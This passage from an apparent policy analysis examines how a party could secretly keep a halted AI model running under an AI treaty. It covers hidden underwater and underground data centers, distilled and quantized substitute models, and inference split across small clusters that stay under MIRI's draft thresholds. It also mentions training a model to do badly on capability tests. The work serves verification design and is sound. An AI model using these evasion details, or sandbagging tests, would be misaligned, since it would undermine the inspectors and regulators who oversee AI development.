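Construction could reveal a new secret room, but a cheater who uses existing space is most likely to be caught by people inside the building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests video surveillance and checks on everything that leaves the site, which would make it harder to move chips between inspections. Inspectors could also compare the electricity entering the building with the readings for each declared room. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*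 suggests that the comparison could tightly limit the power left for hidden chips, though nobody has yet worked out how tightly.

Military bases are harder to inspect because the state has a legitimate reason to refuse entry. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, since that would make verification much more difficult. A base may also have its own power supply. They note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Satellites could detect new construction on a base, but the owner could explain it in many ways, and repairs would not stand out from the ordinary traffic.

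The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem with "managed access", which lets a state cover secret equipment and switch off computer screens before inspectors come in. This could work reasonably well for a complete halt. Scher and colleagues say that a data center is immediately recognizable from inside, so inspectors wouldn't need to read any files to identify one. But if the halt let some AI chips keep running, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, which the military would want to keep secret.

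### Underwater

An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, connected to shore by a cable that carries power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues published a study of whether a state could secretly train a leading AI model underwater on 100,000 H100s.

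Such a project would need 150–200 MW of power and about 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Supplying the power would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry far more, and cooling would be easier than on land. The study gives no total cost, but it lists the work at sea as perhaps the largest extra expense. The capsules and cables would also be expensive.

Repair is the worst problem. During a training run, technicians often have to clean or reconnect cables by hand, and one fault can interrupt the whole cluster. In current designs, nobody can reach a broken machine until a ship raises the capsule. The operator could install many spare parts and connections, but Teague and colleagues still expect long delays.

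**Heat** would be hard to detect from above. The study estimates the warming of the water as

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing).

Even if 200 MW of heat went into a strip of sea only 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the temperature rise to about 0.3 °C. That is within natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which rules out many of the places where secret construction would otherwise be easiest.

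**Sound** is somewhat more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and the study estimates the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels underwater at one meter, less than a single offshore wind turbine. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, probably inside the suspect's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at similar frequencies, so inspectors would still need an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source.

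Satellites can't see capsules 30 meters down, but they can watch the shipyards and ships needed to build and install them. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and a similar set of shipyards could make large pressure vessels. The world has roughly 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables. Construction is therefore most likely to reveal the project, followed by repair. A state that finished laying its cables before the agreement began would avoid much of this risk.

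Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places. But they considered a training run, and frequent repairs are less of a problem for inference, because a failure in one copy of the model doesn't stop the others.

The 10,000-agent program could also fit in one 2 MW capsule, the size that the study assumes. Suppose nobody could repair it for two years and each fault disabled an entire eight-chip machine. At the repair rate in the electricity study, about 37% of the machines would still be working at the end. Microsoft's servers failed at only one-eighth of the rate on land, and at that lower rate about 88% would survive. A cheater could therefore start with between 1,700 and 4,100 chips and still have 1,500 after two years. (Microsoft's capsule contained no GPUs, so the higher survival rate may be optimistic.)

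One capsule would also be harder to detect while running. By the study's formulas, it would warm a 15-meter strip of water by about 0.02 °C, and a listening device could detect it from no more than 3 km away. But the cheater would still need a pressure vessel, a cable and a ship to deploy a system that could fit in the corner of a warehouse, so there seems to be little reason to run inference underwater, even though it is feasible.

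### Underground

An underground data center is hidden from satellites, but technicians can still walk in. Teague and colleagues imagine one in a mine or an excavated cavity, with its own power supply and the digging disguised as mining or civil works. They don't estimate the cost, but digging a new cavern would probably cost far more than renting a warehouse. Reusing a mine or military tunnel could save much of that expense.

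Construction is the riskiest stage for a cheater who digs a new site, because the excavated rock has to go somewhere. In an existing tunnel, operation is probably riskier, because 2 MW of heat still has to leave through air vents or cooling water. Repair adds little risk, especially if people and trucks already use the entrance.

Power lines help reveal a hidden data center only if it is large. Scher and colleagues note that satellites can see the lines feeding a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips, and they doubt that any large data center currently relies on buried lines. But an ordinary local line in the United States carries about 6 MW, and the 10,000-agent program would need only a third of that.

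Koopmanschap and Barten suggest listening for vibrations from fans and cooling compressors. The sensors have to be close to the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. The owner could also dampen the vibrations.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plants are the best-known recent example of large sites that a country hid on its own territory. Iran began building the plant at Natanz around 2001, with its main halls underground. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington and described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment site. The source of the exiles' information is still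 disputed, and US intelligence may already have known about the plant.

Iran built its second plant, Fordow, in tunnels at a military base near the city of Qom. Iran later said that it began the project in 2007, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) questioned that date because satellite images suggested that work was under way by 2006. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time. Iran told the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that the site had been discovered, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly four days later.

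Natanz stayed secret for a year or two and Fordow for about two or three. Exiles and intelligence agencies exposed them, and satellite images helped establish what they were. International inspectors were already visiting Iran's declared nuclear sites but found neither plant. These times may understate how long a site can stay hidden, because they leave out any site that nobody has found.

Both discoveries came before the plants had enriched any uranium. Investigators would have much less time to find a hidden AI deployment, since it could begin useful work within weeks of its 188 machines arriving in an existing building. If it stayed secret for two years, as Fordow did, its 10,000 agents would have done nearly two years of work.

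## Replacing the halted model with a smaller one

The routes described so far all keep the halted model at full size, so the cheater has to hide at least 8 to 16 AI chips and usually many more. Switching to a smaller model that can do most of the same work lets the cheater hide far fewer. A good model with 27 billion parameters fits on one gaming card. A smaller deployment is harder to find, but the model is somewhat less capable, and making it may leave records from before the halt.

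### How developers shrink a model

Distillation starts with a large set of questions and tasks. The developer runs the large model (the teacher) on them, throws out the bad answers, and trains a smaller model (the student) to produce the good ones. The student is usually an existing small model that can already read and write. At each token, the training software measures how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's:

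*L* = − Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) × ln *q*(*v*)

Here *v* is each possible next token, *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it, Σ sums over all possible tokens, and *L* is the loss. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss. Suppose the teacher gives one token an 80% chance and another 20%. A student that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.69. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to 0.50, the minimum for these teacher probabilities.

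Someone who buys answers over the internet usually sees only the text. In that case *p* is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, and the loss is −ln *q* for that token. A party faking its own halt owns the teacher and has all the probabilities, so it can learn more from each answer than a buyer can.

Quantization leaves the number of weights alone and stores each one less precisely. For a model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, the arithmetic is:

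| Bits per weight | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 54 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 27 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 13.5 GB |

Four bits allow only 16 different values, far too few for the whole model to share. The format AxionML uses for another Qwen model therefore gives each group of 16 weights its own 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the values to suit that group and adds half a bit per weight. Other formats keep some weights at higher precision, so real files are somewhat larger than the table's figures. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running a 17 GB version on a laptop.

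Sparse designs like Kimi's save computation instead of memory. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* describes a model with 35 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token, so each token takes about 6 billion operations, compared with Kimi's 64 billion. If the number of chips fell in proportion, the 10,000-agent program would need about 140 H100s instead of 1,500. That is optimistic, because the resources needed to handle long texts don't fall as fast. Qwen 3.8 27B isn't sparse and needs about 54 billion operations per token, so switching to it from Kimi would save a lot of memory but hardly any computation.

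Most of a sparse model's weights are idle at any moment, so the operator can keep them in slower and cheaper memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that one company ran a 748-billion-parameter model this way with a single gaming card.

### How much ability survives

A well-known early test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released several small models along with its large reasoning model, R1. It had made the small ones by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Epoch AI lists scores for the 32-billion-parameter version, for the Qwen model of the same size from four months earlier, and for OpenAI's o1, which was roughly as capable as R1.

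| Test | Earlier Qwen model, 32 billion | Distilled model, 32 billion | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 47% | 62% | 75% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 70% | 74% | 84% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 26 | 41 | 52 |

Distillation closed a little over half of the gap to o1 on the first and third tests, but less than a third of it on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge. This is consistent with a way of reasoning being easier to distill than factual knowledge, though one model is weak evidence.

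Test scores are also weak evidence of whether anyone would want to use the resulting model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work even with the full R1. That is surely too sweeping, but they are contrasting R1 with large open models of mid-2026, such as Kimi K3, which they think can do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay for.

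Small models have improved a lot since then. The next table compares some of them with larger models from about the same date.

| Date | Smaller model | Larger model | Test | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3 30B (31 billion) | Grok 4 | GPQA Diamond | 71% | 87% |
| July 2026 | Inkling Small (276 billion) | Inkling (975 billion) | Artificial Analysis index | 40 | 41 |
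| August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 27B (27 billion) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) | Artificial Analysis index | 52 | 53 |

The Inkling scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). Thinking Machines, an American company, released the two models two weeks apart. At 4 bits per weight, Inkling needs at least seven H100s and Inkling Small needs two.

Qwen 3.8 27B, in the last row, is small enough for a laptop, yet it scored within a point of a model about sixty times its size (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). It still trailed the best large models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on the same day and scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

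Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, which now combines nine tests, including long office projects, coding and hard science problems. On a later version, it gives Qwen 3.8 27B 20 points. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)* gives 25 to the large Inkling, which was 11 points behind Qwen in the summer. If both scores come from the same version, which seems likely but isn't certain, changing the tests was enough to put the large model back in front. Scores from different versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that one tiny model dropped from 23 to 15 in a single update. An analyst who wants to know what a hidden small model could do should therefore test it on the work that the halt was meant to stop, and give little weight to a general score.

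### What small models lose

The clearest loss is in factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, the large Inkling answered 40% of questions correctly and Inkling Small 31%. Qwen 3.8 27B got about 17% on what may be a slightly different version of the test. Artificial Analysis says that lower accuracy is typical of models with fewer parameters, which makes sense because a smaller file has less room for facts. A cheater can partly make up for this by giving the model a library of documents to search, which needs storage but no AI chips.

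The evidence on long tasks is mixed. Inkling Small succeeded on 15% of the tasks in a test of banking work, compared with 24% for the larger model. It scored higher than the larger model on a test of longer office projects, but mostly because it presented its work better. The two models met 20% and 19% of the graders' requirements.

Even a small difference in reliability matters in a long task. In a hypothetical example, a model that works unsupervised, gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish only 13% of the time. A short test would barely distinguish the two models.

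Users report similar results. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running small Qwen models in a software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis couldn't trust the models to work unsupervised because they got stuck in endless loops and made things up. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that a newer model with 26 billion parameters beat Qwen 3.8 27B on most published coding tests. In the first independent test on real coding work, however, the newer model read the code but edited no files.

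These problems get worse with heavier quantization. Ellis saw loops and made-up facts most often after quantizing a model to fit a consumer graphics card. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Qwen 3.8 27B that stores about two bits per weight, in a 7.2 GB file. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but scored 12 out of 47 on a sorting task, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. This is one hobbyist's test of one task, and all the losses came from the same part of the task, so the result shows that heavy quantization can do damage but not how much to expect.

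Small models may also need more tokens to reach the same answer, which uses up some of the saving in chips. Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B, at its default setting, for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The model took 21 minutes and produced about 22,000 tokens of reasoning before a 3,000-token answer. In a July comparison by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini averaged 78,000 tokens per task and Inkling Small averaged 24,000. A cheater choosing a small model would have to consider tokens per finished task as well as chips per token.

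This suggests that a small model is a fair substitute for answering questions, sorting documents, translating, or writing short programs that a person will check, but a poor one for the 10,000-agent program, which relies on agents that work for hours without help.

### How far small models trail the best ones

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single consumer graphics card to match the leading models. It assumed 4-bit weights and some room for working memory, which allowed about 27 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to the best models within those limits and another to the best models of any size, and measured the time between them. The small models were about 7 months behind on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, 6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and 12 months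 behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

Epoch AI's later measurements cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need far more than one card. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the lag at four months in May 2026. These figures can't simply replace the ones for consumer cards, but they suggest that downloadable models in general were keeping pace.

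The real lag is probably longer than the tests indicate. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same holds for models that run on one card, they trail by one to two years instead of 6 to 12 months.

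Epoch AI's scores also offer a test of the popular claim that a small model today matches a large one from a year or two ago. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond and 1,275 on LM Arena. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, beat both scores in June 2024. Qwen3 32B passed GPT-4o on all four measures in April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o came out. Eight months after o1's release in December 2024, the small models were close to it but had not matched it on every test. So the claim holds for one year on these tests, and two years is a reasonable guess after allowing for the tests' flaws. It doesn't hold for factual recall, and nobody seems to have tested it properly for long unsupervised work.

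### What happens in a halt that lasts for years

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago did the leader perform as well as the follower does now?) from a forward-looking one (how long will the follower need to reach the leader's present level?). Nearly all published lags are backward-looking. For a halt, the forward-looking gap is more relevant, because the halted model stays where it is while smaller ones may keep improving.

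In Epoch AI's LM Arena figures, the leading models were gaining 80 points a year and the small ones 125. The small models lagged by 12.4 months, or about 83 points, a gap they would close in roughly eight months if the leaders stopped. Doubling the gap, in case the tests overstate the small models' ability, gives 16 months. If a halt froze today's best models and left small ones free to improve at the old rate, anyone with a gaming graphics card might have something comparable within a year or two, at least for the kind of conversation that LM Arena measures. After that, a party would have much less reason to run the halted models in secret.

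Small models might not keep improving at the old rate, though. They have improved partly through distillation, or learning from large models, which a complete halt would make unavailable. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes work by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation end up waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. A training limit would slow improvement further. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, over the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

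A halt could not recall the small models that people have already downloaded. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 27B in April 2026 and Qwen 3.8 27B in August, and *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026) reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on December 4. Downloaded copies give every party a minimum level of AI, so secret distillation gives a cheater only the improvement over that minimum.

### What distillation looks like to a provider

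A party that distills someone else's model has to get that model's answers from the provider, who may notice. The best descriptions of this kind of distillation come from American accusations against Chinese companies in 2026.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so few would have stood out by volume.

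Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts. It saw tens of thousands of variations on the same request, all aimed at one narrow skill, from accounts that shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Some requests made sense only as training material, such as those from DeepSeek's accounts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer or grade other answers against a scoring guide. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers through technical details of the requests.

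The US government then took up the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo about actors, mostly based in China, who used proxy accounts to copy American models. In September, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. It advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. It also suggests subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the models they train learn less.

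Chinese developers are well documented to train on the outputs of American models, and the Reuters review published by AsiaOne found evidence of this in their own papers and patents. The dispute is mostly about how much the companies took and whether they were entitled to it. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. The accusers have a commercial or political interest, and some details of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although R1 had been available since January 2025.

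The same review shows that a distillation project can be small. The Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lawfare mentions a case at Google involving 100,000 queries. A provider would probably notice millions of similar requests but almost certainly miss 5,000.

Once a halt begins, a provider's old records may show which outsiders collected many of the halted model's answers and are therefore likely to have a partial copy of it. If the model really is off, nobody can collect more answers.

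### What is left when the owner does it

A party that distills its own model needs no fake accounts, and generating the training answers can take very little time. Suppose it copies DeepSeek's method and generates 800,000 answers. At 5,000 tokens each, which is a guess, that makes 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's public service was generating 168 billion tokens a day in early 2025, a rate at which 4 billion would take 34 minutes. A company with many customers may already have enough answers in its logs.

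Training a 32-billion-parameter student for three passes over those tokens takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a quarter of the reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the chips reach 40% of their rated speed, the run takes about 1,600 H100-hours, or just over a week on one eight-chip machine. At $2 per H100-hour, it costs around $3,200. A better student would need more data and several attempts, but even a hundred times as much work would take less than two hours at a data center with 100,000 chips.

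Chip records are therefore unlikely to reveal the training run unless somebody labeled it honestly. Staff and documents are better sources of evidence. A party that wants to rely on the student model will test it against the original, which produces results and messages that inspectors can look for and engineers who remember the tests. Nearly all of this happens before the halt, so inspectors should ask for a list of the small models the party trained in the preceding year or two, along with the data it used, and interview the staff early.

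After that, only the file remains. At 17 GB it fits on a cheap memory stick, and an inspector who finds it may not be able to tell what it is, because many companies legitimately keep small models and a student model that started as Qwen still has Qwen's structure.

### Whether the halt covers the copy

If a halt names only the original model, a quantized copy probably falls under it. It has the same number of weights, each rounded, and no ordinary reader would call it a different model. But a lawyer could object that few of the stored numbers are the same, and an inspector searching for an exact match with the original file wouldn't find one. The agreement can easily prevent this by covering "the model in any numerical format, including compressed or further trained versions."

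The halt probably doesn't cover a distilled copy, because the student has different weights and often comes from another company's model. Existing rules don't help much. Distillation isn't illegal, and although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs, those terms don't stop a company from distilling its own model. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions for their customers.

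Negotiators could extend the halt to any model trained on the original's outputs, but this would cover a surprisingly wide range of models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training Inkling. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had trained on Claude. If so, halting Claude and everything descended from it might switch off an American model whose developer never took anything from Claude directly. Requiring a minimum amount of training data from the halted model would protect such cases, but the Shanghai project used only 5,000 answers, so any minimum high enough to exempt accidental descendants might also exempt deliberate copies.

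The other approach is to ban any model that scores above a certain level on agreed tests, whether or not it descends from the halted model. This catches a good copy however its owner made it. It would also catch models that the public has already downloaded. The index scores for Qwen 3.8 27B show how much the result depends on the choice of tests, and the owner could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

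A duty to declare would be easier to enforce than either ban. On the first day of the halt, each party could list every model it had trained on the original's outputs and roughly how many outputs it used. The parties could then agree on which models may stay in service. If inspectors later found an unlisted model trained this way, they wouldn't have to prove how closely it resembled the original, because the omission would itself be a breach.

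## Spreading the work over small clusters and personal devices

A model that fits on one gaming graphics card can run in any room with a power socket, and a full-size model can run in many small clusters instead of one large one. Each small site is harder to find than a data center, but the cheater gets less work out of each chip and usually has to trust more people.

### Why inference divides more easily than training

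When several groups of chips train one model, each group works through its own share of the data, and the groups then have to combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that developers have traditionally done this over very fast links inside a single cluster. Inference doesn't require copies of a model to combine results, so a hundred copies in a hundred towns can answer different requests with no connection between them. Each copy only needs to fit in the memory of one machine, or of a few machines in the same room.

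A copy of a model that doesn't fit in a computer's memory is usually too slow to be much use. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) describes running a 134 GB model from a computer's solid-state drive. Each token required reading about 12 GB of weights, and the computer produced at most 0.44 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take at least 38 minutes. A usable speed of 10 tokens per second would require reading about 120 GB per second.

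A copy that fits on a chip but has few users wastes most of the chip's capacity. *Exstill* (2026) reports tests of a small model on one Nvidia B300, a recent data center chip. With one user, the chip generated about 465 tokens per second, using 994 millijoules per token. With sixteen users, it generated about 2,500 tokens per second, using 347 millijoules per token. Giving each of the sixteen users a separate chip would take sixteen times the hardware and nearly three times the energy per token, although each user would get faster answers.

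### Small clusters, workstations and phones

| Hardware | Model | Output (tokens per second) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Kimi, 1 trillion parameters | About 1,800 (estimate) | 26 kW with cooling |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | Gemma 3, 27 billion | About 98 | 306 W |
| Laptop with an RTX 4050, on battery | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 132 | 34 W |
| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 24 | Not measured |
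| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 10 | Not reliably measured |

**A cluster of 16 H100s** has 1,280 GB of memory, enough for two copies of Kimi at half a byte per weight. The estimate in the table is slightly high because it uses the 115 tokens per second per chip that SemiAnalysis measured on H200s, which have faster memory. At that rate, one cluster could run about 60 agents, so the 100-agent unit would need two clusters.

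The 10,000-agent program is much harder to spread out. The earlier estimate of 1,500 chips assumed large, efficient batches. LMSYS found that H100s in groups of 16 produced only about a fifth as much per chip as a large cluster, which would raise the requirement to roughly 8,000 chips in 500 clusters. Starting from the SemiAnalysis figure and allowing for the agents' longer texts gives nearly the same result. At $40,000 per chip, the hardware would cost about $320 million instead of $60 million.

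**Workstations** can run good small models. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the source of the speed in the table, reports 864 watt-hours per million tokens for four users with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Batching helps here too. A card running a 20-billion-parameter model used only 25 watt-hours per million tokens with 64 users and a lighter workload. At the slower rate, about 31 cards could produce as much text as the 100-agent unit, though with a weaker model.

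Memory is the main weakness of consumer cards. *DeServe* (2025) notes that a 70-billion-parameter model that fits on two H100s needs eight RTX 4090s. But several ordinary computers can share a model. In *Cascadia* (2026), Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam ran the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on eleven Intel PCs with 64 GB of memory each, connected by an ordinary office network. Each PC held six of the model's 66 layers and passed its results to the next. The cluster reached 60 tokens per second when serving 88 requests at once, which is less than one per second for each request. It averaged 6 to 10 tokens per second when tested with one request at a time. The eleven computers produced about half as much as a single H200 running Kimi.

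**Phones and small laptops** are limited mainly by heat, power and memory. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four devices the same essay prompt twenty times in a row. The iPhone heated up and lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs, while the Samsung phone lost about 15% over all twenty. A Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) with an added AI chip sustained 6.9 tokens per second on less than 2 watts. All four ran a model under 1 GB, with a 2,048-token context limit. A model that small can summarize a message or answer a simple question, but it can't replace the agents in the 10,000-agent program, however many phones run it.

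Electricity records are also less useful for finding the smallest deployments. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* rules out homes as hiding places for 16 H100s, because their power use would stand out and they would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. But a gaming card draws about a quarter as much power as an average American home, and millions of people already own one.

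### Splitting one copy over the internet

A cheater with only small machines in different places could split a single copy of a model among them. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model across three chips, one each in California, New Jersey and Canada. Each machine held some of the layers and sent its intermediate results to the next. The system produced 108 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests, or about 3.4 per request.

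The internet connection between sites is the bottleneck. In an earlier test by the same team, with machines in three eastern states, sending data between sites took 1.4 times as long as the computation. The system reduces the delay by compressing data and splitting requests into groups, so that a chip can work on one group while another group's results are in transit. When the researchers limited the connections to 20 megabits per second, the speed of a slow home connection, the system still produced 67 tokens per second.

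Progress in splitting one model across many sites has been modest. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that Petals, an earlier volunteer-run system, generated about one token per second for each request with a 176-billion-parameter model. A cheater who can afford 16 H100s has little reason to accept such speeds, and the constant traffic would link the sites to one another. Running a separate copy of the model at each site avoids both the slow speed and the traffic.

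### MIRI's threshold and the 2026 revision

The most detailed proposal for controlling small clusters is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work together, or if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.

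Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because training on them would be slow. It would take about a week to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where the outright ban begins. They also wanted a limit that hobbyists wouldn't cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so a much lower limit would be hard to enforce. They leave open lowering it to 8.

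MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) described a loophole in which a developer could train a large model on many clusters, each just below the treaty's limit and connected by ordinary internet. The treaty already banned this, but if inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to test how well this would work. It assumes that sites have connections of 100 megabits per second, train separately for a number of steps, and then exchange compressed updates. It also limits the cheater to two years. The central calculation can be written as

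effective training = raw computing × *η* × *χ*.

Here *η* is the share of the computing left after the losses from splitting the work. These losses arise because copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, compression makes the updates less accurate, and averaging many different copies loses some of what each has learned. The second factor, *χ*, is a penalty for training a smaller model than ideal because a larger one wouldn't fit at each site. In the cheapest simulated run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, *η* is 0.37 and *χ* is 0.63, so less than a quarter of the raw computing contributes to the model's quality. The run still needs only 34 sites and $31 million of hardware. Passing 10<sup>26</sup> takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

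The cheapest setups often used chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. MIRI therefore added a second limit, which also requires clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory to register.

MIRI's April post says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. Rahman's May paper also finds that a model of equal quality would need about five times as many sites, but that a 10<sup>25</sup> run would cost only about 50% more. The largest model that fits at one unregistered site falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

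These numbers are quite uncertain. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 copies and applied them to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a modified version of the simulator with connections ten times faster, in which a 10<sup>26</sup> run needs only 298 sites that meet both limits, about one-sixteenth of Rahman's figure. The conclusion that more memory per site helps the cheater seems more reliable than any particular number of sites.

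### What carries over to inference

Very little of the penalty for splitting up training applies to inference. Separate copies of a model don't exchange updates during inference, so they can't drift apart, and slow connections hardly affect them. A 16-chip cluster running 60 agents sends out about 7 KB of text per second, far below the 25-gigabit limit. The only large loss comes from smaller batches, and the 100-agent unit was already too small to benefit from large ones.

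Memory also limits inference much less than training. Training takes about 14 bytes per parameter because it stores several other numbers alongside each weight, so a 91-billion-parameter model fills 1,280 GB. A finished model needs only half a byte or one byte per parameter, plus working memory, so the same cluster can run a model more than ten times larger than the largest it can train.

The new limit does make inference harder for a cheater whose chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the original wording, an unregistered cluster of 50 A100s could have held seven copies of Kimi. The revised wording allows only 16 A100s, enough for two copies, so the cheater would need about three times as many sites to use the same chips. The limit changes nothing for H100s, since 16 of them reach both limits. By Rahman's figures, 16 of Nvidia's newer GH200s stay just under the computing limit,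 but their 2,304 GB of memory puts them well over the new memory limit. Six GB200s stay under both limits and count as about 15 H100-equivalents, but based on LMSYS's large-cluster test, they would generate text as fast as nearly 30 H100s.

MIRI's figure of five times as many sites therefore doesn't apply to inference. A training run must complete a certain amount of computation before it produces the model the cheater wants, and the penalties determine how many sites that takes. But an inference program can start with one site and add others as needed. The 100-agent unit would fit in two clusters that the treaty doesn't require anyone to register.

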